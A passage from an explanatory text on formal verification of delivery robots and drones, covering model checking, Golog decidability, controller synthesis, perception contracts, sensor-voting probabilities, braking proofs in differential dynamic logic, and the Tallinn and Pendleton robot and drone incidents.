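The first property is false, because the drone could shuttle north and south forever. The second is true, because the drone can move in the right direction from wherever it is.

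"Can still arrive" is a good test for dead ends, though it is a weak guarantee for a customer. The crossing robot fails it in states 3 and 4, from which delivery is impossible. If a technician might repair the camera, those states can also lead to states 1 and 2, and the robot passes. It would still fail "will arrive", because the technician might never come.

Serbinowska and colleagues also tested a drone that chose its moves with a neural network, on a smaller grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks, one that matched its training data perfectly and one that matched it 99.95% of the time. BehaVerify ran both networks on all 10,000 combinations of position and goal and stored the outputs in a table, so the results are exact for these networks. The drone never enters an obstacle with either network. With the first, it always reaches its goal unless the goal lies inside an obstacle,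 but with the second, it can stop short of the goal and stay there.

A model checker tests only the properties that somebody writes down. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt, as closely as they could, a drone's behaviour tree that other researchers had published with an earlier tool. They added the requirement that the drone must land when its battery is critical, and the tree did not meet it. If the battery is low, the tree can start a navigation action, and it skips the battery checks while that action is running. The drone then flies on even if the battery becomes critical. The earlier researchers' specification did not mention the battery, so their tool did not check for this fault.

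The number of states is the main practical limit, since each additional yes-or-no fact can double it. In one test with a tree of 263 nodes, treating every visit to a node as a separate step gave about 2^226 possible states. BehaVerify treats a whole run through the tree as one step, which reduced the number to about a thousand.

### What has to be true for the parcel to arrive

No change to the crossing rules can make them guarantee delivery while keeping the robot safe, because no rule can repair a camera or stop the traffic. "Every accepted parcel is eventually delivered" therefore needs an environment assumption. An obvious candidate, if technicians do repair cameras, has two parts:

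```
always eventually camera_ok
always eventually road_clear
```

"Always eventually" means that the condition keeps coming true, again and again without end. But these assumptions are too weak. Suppose the robot alternates between state 2, where the camera works and a van is passing, and state 3, where the road is clear and the camera is dead. Both assumptions hold and the robot never crosses. The two conditions have to hold at the same moment:

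```
always eventually (camera_ok and road_clear)
```

Every path that satisfies this assumption passes through state 1 and so ends in a delivery. If the signal could turn red, `green` would also have to be inside the brackets.

A maintenance contract and a traffic count might support this assumption, but it could be false at a crossing on a very busy road. The assumption also sets no deadline, so a repair made months later would satisfy it.

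### Golog

The crossing has five states because the example contains one robot, one road and one parcel. A delivery company does not know in advance how many parcels it will carry, and a model checker cannot list an unlimited number of states. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for *Golog*, a language for writing robot programs based on a logical theory of actions.

The theory describes how each action changes the world. For every fluent (a property that can change), it has an axiom such as this one:

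```
aboard(p) is true after action a if and only if
    a is load(p), or
    aboard(p) was true before and a is not unload(p)
```

As in the event calculus, a parcel that is aboard stays aboard until something removes it. The program then combines actions, and it can leave some choices open:

```
( pick p: waiting(p)? ; load(p) ; drive(high_street) ; unload(p) )*
```

The question mark tests a condition, the semicolon means "then", and the star means "repeat any number of times". The programmer doesn't specify which parcel `p` to take, so the Golog system chooses one that lets the program continue. The theory may describe the starting situation only partly, so a proof has to cover every situation that fits the description. *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs* adds that robots' tasks are often open-ended, so their programs never finish.

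Verification of Golog programs is *undecidable* in general, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program and property. Zarrieß and Claßen (2014), in *On the Decidability of Verifying LTL Properties of GOLOG Programs*, showed that three restrictions together make the problem decidable, and that it becomes undecidable again if any one of them is dropped. Applied to deliveries, the restrictions have these consequences:

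| Restriction | What engineers can't write | What they can still write |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas use at most two variables, though they may count | No robot in the fleet carries two parcels for the same customer | The same rule for one named robot, or "at most four parcels on board" |
| The program has no "pick" | Take any waiting parcel, including those that customers book later | Take parcel 1, 2 or 3 |
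| Actions have only local effects, on objects that they name | Driving the robot moves everything inside it | Loading parcel 1 puts parcel 1 on board |

The ban on non-local effects is the most awkward restriction for deliveries, because driving changes the location of every parcel inside the robot. *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions* (Zarrieß and Claßen, 2016) relaxes this ban. It proves that verification remains decidable if the dependencies between properties affected by actions and the properties that determine those effects never form a cycle. In this example, a parcel's change of location depends on whether it is inside the robot, but whether it is inside does not depend on its location, so there is no cycle. Verification also remains decidable with cycles if the formulas that pick out the affected objects contain no "for all" or "there exists".

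The proof that the general problem is undecidable uses an infinite chain of objects and a marker that actions move one place up or down. The marker's position works as a counter, and a program with two such counters can carry out any computation. An algorithm that could verify all these programs could therefore also decide whether any given computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

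Two delivery robots on an endless pavement would be enough to build those counters if their actions were `forward` and `back`, which move a robot to the next or previous paving stone. An action that names its destination, such as `drive(stone_7)`, does not cause this problem. In practice, engineers would limit the pavement to a fixed number of stones, which removes the endless chain.

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) lists another decidable case, *bounded* theories, in which no situation involves more than a fixed number of objects. A company with a bounded theory could still carry an unlimited number of parcels over the years if it limited how many were open at once, but the theory could not keep a permanent record of every past delivery. Zarrieß and Claßen point out that checking whether a theory is bounded is itself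 undecidable in general.

Even a decidable verification problem may take a long time to solve. The upper bound that Zarrieß and Claßen proved in 2014 grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. These results also take the theory of actions as given, and Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, warns that such theories usually treat a complicated action like grasping an object as a single step that always succeeds.

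### Checking an aircraft's decisions

The project on Britain's Rules of the Air, which came up earlier as an example of turning law into logic, used model checking on the part of an unmanned aircraft that makes decisions. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, chose three rules:

- If another aircraft approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision, turn right.
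- Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- Do not taxi without permission.

The first two rules were chosen partly because they can conflict. In the formal version, the left-turn rule applies only when nothing is approaching, so avoiding a collision takes priority.

Webster and colleagues first wrote a simple model in which a sensor unit and a navigation manager send alerts to the decision-maker at arbitrary times. The model checker SPIN confirmed all three rules within milliseconds. They then wrote a more advanced decision-maker as an *agent program*, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. It had 44 plans, written in the language Gwendolen. Checking a rule now took minutes or hours, but the model checker worked on the agent program itself, so nobody had to write a separate model.

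To test the method, they removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, a typical programming error. With this error, the aircraft would begin to turn right to avoid the other aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. The model checker found the error when it checked the head-on rule.

They also gave the agent a kind of airmanship. If the other aircraft is visibly about to turn left, the agent turns left, because turning right would make a collision more likely. This breaks the rule as they had formalised it, so they replaced it with three rules, for when the other aircraft's intended direction is right, left or unknown. The agent passed all three. The change seems justified, since pilots are expected to use judgement. But changing a property because the program fails it is an easy way to hide a fault, so somebody other than the programmer should approve the new version.

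All of these are safety properties, and an aircraft that never left its parking position would satisfy them. They are also about the agent's beliefs. Under the formal head-on rule, whenever the agent *believes* an object is approaching, it also *believes* its direction is right.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, defend this choice. Nobody can model the real world exactly, so they verify what the agent decides and leave the effects of its decisions to other methods. This separates an agent that knowingly chooses something dangerous from one that does so because its information is wrong. A proof of this kind would rule out the crossing robot choosing to cross when it believes its camera is dead, but the robot could still cross with a dead camera that it believes is working.

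### Building the controller from the goals

With *synthesis*, engineers write down the requirements and a computer builds a controller that meets them. The computer treats the task as a game between the controller and its surroundings, so it needs to know which events the controller can cause, such as setting off, and which it can't, such as a van arriving.

For a goal like "eventually deliver", the computer can work backwards from the goal and mark states, much as a model checker does, except that the robot can now choose its actions. The computer marks a state if the robot has at least one permitted action after which *every* possible response leads to a marked state. The actions that justified each mark make up the controller. If the starting state has no mark, no controller can guarantee the goal.

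At the crossing, state 2 gets no mark because driving out would hit the van and waiting may lead to more waiting. The model checker showed only that this program does not guarantee delivery, whereas synthesis shows that no set of rules could guarantee it without an environment assumption.

In state 3 of the same example, the camera is dead and the road is clear. The computer would select crossing because the model includes the fact that there is no van, but the robot can't detect that. Engineers have to restrict the controller to information that the robot will actually have.

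Synthesis from arbitrary temporal formulas requires an extremely large amount of computation. Zudaire and colleagues limit themselves to safety properties and liveness goals of the form "if these conditions always eventually hold, then those goals are always eventually met". For such requirements, computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states.

Their delivery example has a drone that flies between three places, A, B and C, on a map divided into 12 cells. Packages of type 1 go from A to C, type 2 from C to A, and type 3 from B to C. The requirements are, in words:

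- Pick up and release each type only at the right places. For type 1, this is `always ((grab1 -> at_A) and (release1 -> at_C))`.
- On reaching a package's destination, do not move on before releasing it.
- Never fly empty, because the drone needs a minimum weight.
- Always eventually release a package of each type.

The first three are safety properties and the last is a liveness property. The synthesised controller follows a route that nobody wrote by hand. It picks up package 1 at A, flies to B for package 3, continues to C, releases both, picks up package 2 and returns to A.

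Zudaire and colleagues then change the mission mid-flight by adding a place D and new destinations. The computer builds a new controller that can take over wherever the drone is and whatever it is carrying. If the new controller takes over before the drone reaches C, the drone does not release packages 1 and 3 there, because C is no longer their destination.

They did not fly this example. Their flights and simulations were of other missions, all with a change of plan on the way:

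| Mission | Aircraft | Map cells | First controller | Updated controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol with new no-fly zones | Real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Patrol, then search for a missing person | Real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |
| Mapping an area with a weakening battery | Simulated aeroplane | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Watching for fires, then inspecting one area | Simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |

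These times are short enough for an operator to change a mission during a flight. Zudaire and colleagues judged informally whether each aircraft behaved as intended, so the flights are evidence that the method is practical but do not measure its reliability.

Hofmann and Claßen combine synthesis with Golog. An engineer writes part of the strategy as a Golog program, and the computer fills in the open choices so that the program achieves its goal whatever the environment does. In their example of a coffee-serving robot, customers may order at any time and the robot may drop the cup. The environment may also act several times before the robot can respond, which many earlier methods did not allow.

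If the synthesis software is sound, the controller matches its specification, so engineers don't have to check one against the other. The assumptions can still be wrong. In the delivery example, the drone can pick up a package whenever it is at the right place, which assumes that another package is always waiting. If A runs out of packages, the drone releases package 2 there and has nothing to carry. It is not allowed to fly empty, so it stays at A.

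Mistakes in the goals also remain. The drone would satisfy "always eventually release a package of type 1" by always taking the newest package while the oldest one stayed at A forever, so this goal doesn't guarantee that every accepted parcel is eventually delivered. When the mission changes, the old liveness goals lapse unless the operator adds a rule to keep them. Zudaire and colleagues designed it this way so that an operator can abandon pending deliveries in an emergency, but an operator who doesn't know this could strand a customer's parcel.

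Goals of the form "if the assumption holds, then deliver" need particular care, because they are also true when the assumption is false. For example, if the assumption is that the camera keeps working, a controller that can switch the camera off can satisfy the specification by doing so, without delivering anything.

Synthesis can also produce behaviour that nobody thought to rule out. In the fire simulation, the quadcopter made a full turn on the spot while changing missions. The requirements neither called for the turn nor prohibited it.

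## When the machine's beliefs are false

Suppose the signal at the crossing is red and the camera software reports it as green. The camera is working and has detected no vehicle, so at moment 3 the program holds these facts:

```
at_kerb(3).
green(3).
camera_ok(3).
```

Under the second version of the rules, `clear(3)` follows, then `cross(3)`, and the robot drives out on red. These rules meet their specification for every set of input facts, including this one, so there is no faulty rule to repair. (The simulated s(CASP) drone could not make this mistake, because its facts came from the simulator's own record.)

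### Two ways to say "never cross on red"

Let `light_green` stand for the actual colour of the signal, and keep `green` for the robot's belief about it. The requirement then has two versions:

```
always (cross -> light_green)
always (cross -> green)
```

Other road users care about the first requirement, which is about the signal, but the proofs establish the second, which is about the robot's belief. The completion of the second version of the rules makes `cross(T)` true only if `green(T)` is true, so the belief requirement follows in one step. `light_green` doesn't appear in the rules, so they imply nothing about the actual signal.

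To prove the requirement about the signal, engineers would have to declare `light_green/1` as a further input and add an environment assumption that connects the two:

```
assumption: forall T (green(T) -> light_green(T)).
```

The proof then takes two steps, from `cross` to `green` and from `green` to `light_green`. But it assumes that the camera software never reports green at a red light, which nobody can promise for a real camera. This assumption makes the proof succeed by excluding the dangerous case, as did the first version's assumption that every camera always works.

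Engineers get a more honest result if their rules about the surroundings allow for a misreading:

```
green(T) :- light_green(T).
green(T) :- light_red(T), misread(T).
```

If `light_red(3)` and `misread(3)` are abducible, the s(CASP) query `?- cross(3), light_red(3).` succeeds in both the first and second versions of the crossing program by assuming those two facts. Adding `camera_ok(T)` fixed the dead-camera case because a self-test could supply that fact. No similar fact is available for a misread signal, because software that could detect the error would already have the correct reading.

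### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies drove onto a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. The driver of an approaching bus braked hard, but the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), published by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, reported several injuries. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026), a summary of ERR's coverage, reported up to nine people injured and placed the collision at the corner of Luise and Tehnika streets.

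Starship said the robot misread the signal. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, the company blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page adds that the company announced software changes.

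Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said that "exceptional situations do occur" (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). The exact combination at this junction may have been unusual, but darkness, advertising and several sets of traffic lights are normal on a city street, and a robot that delivers in the evening will meet them often.

In the crossing program's terms, the robot's facts included `green(T)` when the light was red. That only partly explains what happened, because the program also requires that no obstacle be detected, and a bus was coming. The sensors may have missed the bus, or the software may have judged that it was far enough away or would stop. Starship's explanation, as reported by The Machine Record, addresses only the signal.

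The harm was also indirect. The injured people were inside the bus and fell because the driver tried to avoid the robot. An engineer listing the ways a pavement robot could hurt someone might easily miss this one. The robot would still have met a requirement never to run into a pedestrian.

The two companies disagree about what the robot did next. The bus company, Tallinn Transport, said that the robot left the scene before the police arrived, and Wilkins writes that it reportedly continued on its delivery route. Starship replied that, according to its telemetry, the robot was at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Andrei Novikov, a member of the bus company's board, said that the police would have to establish what happened. Until they do, the evidence consists of press reports and statements by two companies with an interest in the outcome. Even a rule that the robot must stay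 after an accident would depend on a belief, such as `collided(T)`, and on a sensor that supplies it.

### Two drones in Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut off their motors in the air at Pendleton, Oregon. After a software update, a false altitude reading had caused the software to register the drones as being on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board lists the case as WPR25LA063. When Flying magazine reported a later MK30 accident in Waco, Texas, it included altitude-sensor failures in testing among the drone programme's past problems.

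As a logic program, the decision might have been a single rule:

```
motors_off(T) :- landed(T).
```

The rule is sensible because spinning propellers are dangerous to anyone who approaches a drone on the ground. The update changed the software that supplied `landed(T)` but not the rule itself, so a team that checked the rule again afterwards would have found it still correct.

An earlier Amazon drone had contact switches that closed when it touched the ground, and its software registered a landing only if two of three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the later MK30. The company disputed that keeping the old system would have prevented the crashes.

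Neither the MK30 nor the Starship robot is known to run a logic program, so the rules given for them here are only illustrations. Any machine that acts on stored facts can make the same mistake, whatever programming language its engineers use.

### How much a green report is worth

How often a robot will act on a false belief depends on more than the quality of its detector. Suppose a detector reports green with probability 0.99 when the light is green and 0.02 when it is red, and the light is equally likely to be either. Out of 1,000 looks, 500 are at a green light and give 495 green reports. The other 500 are at a red light and give 10. Of the 505 green reports, 10 are false:

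P(red | "green") = (0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

A robot that made 100 crossings a day on single reports like these would drive out on red about twice a day.

With the same detector, a larger share of green reports are false if the light is usually red. On a main road, pedestrians might have a red light 80% of the time. Then, in 1,000 looks, the detector falsely reports green in 16 of the 800 looks at a red light and correctly reports green in 198 of the 200 looks at a green light, so 16 of its 214 green reports, or 7.5%, are false.

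The crossing rule makes this worse because it applies at every moment. A robot waiting at a red light checks the signal repeatedly and sets off at the first green report, so each check adds another chance of error. If it checks once a second for 30 seconds, and each check has an independent 2% chance of a false green, the chance of at least one false green is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

An obvious repair is to require two green reports in a row:

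```
cross(T) :- at_kerb(T), green(T), green(T-1), clear(T).
```

If the errors are independent, this lowers the chance of setting off during the 30 seconds to about 1%. But an illuminated advertisement that fools the detector will probably still be there a second later, in which case the second report repeats the mistake and the repair helps very little.

### Three sensors in the rain

Amazon's earlier drone compared different sensors instead of repeating the same measurement. A two-of-three vote takes one rule:

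```
landed(T) :- indicates(A,T), indicates(B,T), A != B.
```

Suppose that each sensor wrongly indicates a landing 1% of the time, independently of the others. The vote gives the wrong answer if exactly two sensors are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

The chance of a wrong decision is about 0.03%, or roughly one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single sensor. A proof can establish that the program never derives `landed(T)` from one sensor alone, but it can't establish the 0.03% figure, which depends on the sensors failing independently, because rain can affect all of them at once.

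| Cause of the errors | One sensor wrong | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults only | 1% | 0.03% |
| Rain, 5% of the time, raises each sensor's error rate to 15% | 1% | 0.31% |
| Half of each sensor's errors come from rain that fools all three together | 1% | 0.51% |

In the second row, the sensors still err independently of one another while it rains, but the vote fails ten times as often as in the first row because the errors cluster in wet weather. In the third row it fails 17 times as often. An engineer who tested the sensors one at a time would measure 1% in every case. To tell the cases apart, the tests have to record all three sensors at the same moments, in both rain and dry weather.

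These figures are relevant to Amazon's reply because if something had caused two sensors to misread at once, they would have outvoted the contact switch, and the drone would have fallen anyway. But a contact switch has different weaknesses from a distance sensor. Mud might jam it, but rain in the air is unlikely to press it, so it is more useful in a vote than another distance sensor.

The software could also require all three sensors to agree. If their errors are independent, the drone would then falsely detect a landing once in a million decisions. But if each sensor also misses a real landing 1% of the time, the drone would miss about 3% of its landings and leave its propellers running. Which error is worse depends on whether the drone is 50 metres up or on the ground next to somebody.

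A software update can also be a shared cause of error, because the same code may process every sensor's readings and the same update may go to every drone. A second drone running the same software therefore provides little reassurance about the first, and in Pendleton both drones crashed.

### Programs that act on probabilities

The crossing program either contains `green(3)` or does not, so it cannot record that the light is 98% likely to be green. In 2015 Belle and Levesque proposed *belief programs*, an extension of Golog in which any action or sensor reading may be unreliable and every test concerns how strongly the robot believes something. In *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022), Liu and Lakemeyer worked out how to state the properties of such programs and which of them a computer can check.

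A belief program for the crossing might have the robot keep looking until it is 99.9% sure that the light is green, and then cross. With the detector described above, each green report multiplies the odds of a green light by 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, and each red report divides them by 98. From even odds, one green report makes the robot 98% sure and a second makes it 99.96% sure, so it has to look at least twice.

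This improves on a bare `green(3)`, but the robot's confidence is only as accurate as its model of the sensor. The calculation treats the second look as independent of the first. If an advertisement causes the errors and affects every look in the same way, the real chance of a red light after two green reports is still about 2%, but the robot calculates 0.04%.

Belief programs can represent this kind of mismatch, because they contain one description of how the sensor works and another of how the robot believes it works. Liu and Lakemeyer give the example of a robot that looks for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2. Suppose the robot starts at 0, while it believes that it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. Its first two steps can go as follows:

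1. It tries to move one place east. The move succeeds half the time, which the robot knows. It now gives position 0 a probability of 1/4, position 1 a probability of 1/2 and position 2 a probability of 1/4.
2. It checks for coffee. If it is really at position 1, the sensor gives a false alarm with probability 0.1. The robot believes that the sensor never errs, so a positive reading makes it certain that it has reached position 2.

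The probability that the robot becomes certain within two steps is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One move from position 0 can't take it to position 2, so it is wrong whenever it becomes certain this early.

A requirement about beliefs can become easier to satisfy as the sensor gets worse. One property Liu and Lakemeyer check is that the probability of certainty within two steps is higher than 0.05. It fails because the probability is exactly 0.05 if the robot starts at position 0 and zero if it starts further west, which their description also allows. With a worse sensor, one with a false-alarm rate of 0.5, the probability from position 0 would rise to 0.25. The property would then hold for that start, even though the robot would be wrong more often.

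It would be useful to know how likely a delivery robot is to be both certain and mistaken. Liu and Lakemeyer's language for properties can't express this, because it allows only statements about what the robot believes. The robot's actual position affects the calculation, since it determines how likely each sensor reading is, but a property can't refer to it. Engineers would need to extend the language to check "never cross on red" as a statement about the signal itself.

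Verification is also undecidable for belief programs in general. Liu and Lakemeyer proved that it remains undecidable even if only an action's probabilities, and not its effects, can depend on the situation. It becomes decidable for properties with a fixed limit on the number of steps, such as "within two steps". The robot may start in any of infinitely many situations, but these fall into finitely many types, and situations of the same type behave alike for that number of steps. The coffee robot's starting positions fall into three types: 0, −1, and anywhere further west. An existing model checker for probabilistic systems, such as PRISM, can then check each type.

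This method only covers statements that limit the number of steps, so it does not cover "The robot will almost certainly find the coffee eventually." The restriction matters less at a crossing, where an engineer can ask what the robot will come to believe within the next 30 looks.

### Perception contracts

A belief program needs a source for figures like 0.99 and 0.02, and a proof about the actual light still needs a link between the report and the light. A *perception contract* provides such a link by stating how large a sensor's error can be under given conditions.

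The simplest contracts put a limit on a measurement. Suppose that a drone's altitude reading is never wrong by more than e, and that the software stops the motors when the reading is at most c. The drone's true height at that moment is then at most c + e. If the engineers accept a fall of at most h, they need

c + e ≤ h.

They also need the motors to stop after a landing. On the ground the true height is zero, but the reading may be as high as e, so c has to be at least e. Both conditions can hold only if e is no more than half of h. For example, to limit the fall to 20 centimetres, the reading has to be accurate to within 10 centimetres. The proof is about the drone's real height and is valid as long as the contract holds. If a drone is 50 metres up and its reading is zero, the contract is broken and the proof no longer applies.

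Nobody can guarantee that a camera system will never misread a red light as green, so a contract for reading the signal has to use a probability. It might require that, within 15 metres of the signal and with no illuminated sign nearby, the software reports green in at most a fraction p of its readings of a red light. The chance of at least one false green in n readings is at most n × p, whether or not the errors are independent. For 30 readings and p = 0.02, this limit is 60%, which is too high to be useful. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000 for each red light, p must be no more than 1 in 3 million.

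Engineers estimate such a bound from trials in which they know the true colour of the light. A detector with error rate p gets through n independent trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After n trials without a mistake, they can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n:

| Bound on the error rate | Trials needed without a mistake |
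|---|---|
| 2% | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

For the robot at the crossing, one trial should be one red light, from the moment the robot arrives until the light changes. Counting each camera image as a trial would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Thirty images of the same light, taken a second apart, share the same advertisement and darkness, so they are not independent.

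A fleet of 1,000 robots that each met 50 red lights a day would meet 300,000 in six days. Determining each light's true colour is harder. The engineers could use records from the signals or have people label the images, but they can't rely on labels from the software under test. They would also have to repeat the trials after any update that affects the detector, including one meant to correct an error like the one in Tallinn.

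The contract's error bound applies only under its stated conditions, so the robot has to avoid or recognise places that don't meet them, perhaps with a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system. An average over a whole city can also hide a single bad junction. If one red light in 200,000 is at a junction where the software always mistakes red for green, the fleet satisfies a bound of 1 in 100,000, yet every robot that meets a red light there drives into the traffic. A contract for each junction would expose the problem but require many more trials. Keeping the robots away from the junction, as Starship did in Tallinn, is much quicker, but requires knowing which junction it is.

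## When actions, timing and surroundings differ from the model

Suppose that at moment 4 the signal is green, the camera works and no vehicle is near enough for the camera to detect. Every fact the program holds is true, and the second version of the crossing rules derives `cross(4)`. A van can still hit the robot, because the rules treat crossing as a single event at moment 4, but a real crossing takes several seconds.

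A robot moving at 1.5 m/s takes 4 seconds to cross a road 6 metres wide. If it also needs 1.28 seconds to reason, about as long as the simulated s(CASP) drone took per action, it reaches the far kerb 5.28 seconds after the camera took its picture. A van at 10 m/s (36 km/h) covers about 53 metres in that time. If the camera software reports vehicles only within 30 metres, `not detected(4)` is correct for a van just out of range, but it does not make crossing safe. A red light should stop the van, but the signal may change while the robot is on the road, as it did for Smith's tractor.

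When crossing takes time, `clear(T)` has to mean that no vehicle can reach the crossing before the robot has left it. Whether this is true depends on speeds and distances, which the crossing rules don't include.

### The distance a robot needs to stop

A robot that sees an obstacle ahead does not stop at once. Let v be its speed, b its braking in m/s², and ε the longest time between a sensor reading and the robot's response to it. During that time the robot keeps its speed and travels vε. It then brakes for v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which takes another v²/(2b). The distance it needs is

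v²/(2b) + vε.

With v = 1.5 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and ε = 1.28 s, this is 1.125 + 1.92, or about 3.05 metres. Nearly two thirds of the distance comes from the reasoning time, so faster reasoning would help this robot more than better brakes. Small changes in the assumptions matter a good deal:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.05 m |
| Reasoning takes 0.05 s | 1.20 m |
| Wet ground halves the braking | 4.17 m |
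| The robot speeds up at 1 m/s² during the reasoning cycle | 6.60 m |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 7.22 m |

A rule such as "brake if the obstacle is within 3.05 metres" would be safe in the first two cases but would cause a collision in the third and fourth. In the last case, the vehicle might stop too late to avoid hitting the person.

### Proving a braking rule

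Distance and speed change continuously, so a proof has to cover every instant between two decisions. *Differential dynamic logic* is designed for such proofs. Its *hybrid programs* combine decisions with differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. The formula `[program] P` means that P is true after every possible run of the program, and `<program> P` means that P is true after at least one.

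Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used this logic for the robot that kept its distance from narrow doorways. A much simplified version, for a robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle at distance d, looks like this:

```
( ( a := -b   or   ?(d > v²/(2b) + vε); a := 0 );
  t := 0;
  { d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1   while v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε }
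)*
```

The question mark, semicolon and star work as in Golog. The robot may always brake, and it may keep its speed if the test succeeds. The line in curly brackets describes the motion, where d' is the rate at which d changes. Motion can end at any time up to ε. The program doesn't specify which option the robot chooses, so a proof covers every controller that respects the test.

The claim to prove is that d stays above zero. The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here it is d > v²/(2b), which means that the robot still has room to stop:

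1. The robot starts at rest, away from the obstacle, so the invariant holds.
2. If the robot brakes for t seconds, it travels vt − bt²/2. Its remaining stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount, so the invariant still holds.
3. If the robot keeps its speed, it travels at most vε. The test guaranteed more than v²/(2b) + vε, so more than v²/(2b) is left.
4. The stopping distance is never negative, so the invariant implies d > 0.

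The full models let the robot accelerate and steer along curves. Mitsch and colleagues verified them with the theorem prover KeYmaera, which did 85% of the proof steps automatically, though people had to supply the invariants. For curved paths, they proved that the robot stays inside a square that grows with time, instead of solving the equations of motion. The speeds, braking and delay are symbols, so one proof covers all their values.

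With moving obstacles, no controller can rule out every collision, since somebody may run into a robot that is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved four different guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | It is at rest if a collision happens | They never exceed a known speed |
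| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | They also have known minimum braking and maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | It avoids what it can see and can stop within the area it sees | They have a known top speed, and those outside its view keep clear |

The proofs also need assumptions about the robot:

- It responds within ε at the latest.
- Its brakes deliver at least b, and it never accelerates by more than a known limit.
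- It starts in a safe state, normally at rest.
- It drives forwards, not sideways or backwards.
- It knows its position and speed exactly, or to within a known error.
- It is a single point, so engineers have to enlarge the obstacles to allow for its actual shape.

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed if the robot keeps a larger gap. If its estimated position may be wrong by a certain amount, the robot adds that amount to the required gap. If the ground may be slippery, it calculates the gap using the weakest braking it could get. Like a perception contract, each extension needs a firm limit on the error.

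A robot in the road needs a considerably larger gap for passive friendly safety than for passive safety. With the figures used above and a van at 10 m/s, passive safety requires about 31 metres. That gives the robot time to stop, but the guarantee holds even if it stops right in front of the van. Passive friendly safety adds 20 metres if the van's driver takes a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², and it still depends on the driver braking.

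Allowing for obstacles that might move can require a robot to slow down. In one of the paper's examples, a robot with 25 centimetres of clearance may pass through a door at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s if an obstacle might move at 1 m/s.

The paper's printed table of distances for moving obstacles repeats the distances for stationary ones, so an engineer should use the formulas instead. For a robot and an obstacle that both move at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a 0.05-second cycle, the table gives 0.61 metres, while the formula gives 1.70 metres. A robot built from the table would have about a third of the space it needs, although the proof is not affected.

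### Actions that fall short

The braking proof allows for weak brakes, but a logic program usually assumes that an action has its full effect. A rule that makes `aboard(parcel)` true after `load(parcel)` is wrong if the gripper drops the parcel. Hofmann points out that the software that controls the gripper may be unable to recover from this, for example if the arm cannot reach the ground. The rules that choose actions then have to cover the case where loading fails.

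Other failures happen within an action and can go unnoticed. In Hofmann's example, a robot drives towards a wall and measures its distance from it. When the robot tries to move one unit, it does so with probability 0.6, stays where it is with probability 0.2, and moves two units with probability 0.2. Its distance sensor is right 80% of the time and otherwise wrong by one unit.

The high-level program contains none of these probabilities. It has an action `goto(near)`, which always succeeds, where "near" means at most two units from the wall. At the lower level, `goto(near)` is a loop in which the robot measures its distance and, while it does not *know* that it is near, moves one unit and measures again. In a sample run, the robot fails to move on its first attempt. Later it reads a distance of 2, but since it could really be at 3, it moves once more. It knows that it is near only after it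 reads a distance of 1.

Hofmann defines conditions under which a high-level program matches a detailed one step by step, so that engineers can reason about the simpler one. Whether the two match depends on the detailed model. For example, if the sensor can be wrong by two units, the robot may stop too early, and `goto(near)` no longer does what the high-level rules say.

Getting even a modest program to run on hardware takes a good deal of this work. In *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI*, Onyedinma, Gavigan and Esfandiari (2020) built a robot to carry mail through the tunnels of Carleton University in Canada. An agent program with explicit beliefs and goals chose the actions, and the robot software ROS turned them into movement. The whole loop from sensor to decision to motor worked on the real robot, but the robot could do only some of the tasks in a complete mail delivery.

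### Hardware that has to be ready in time

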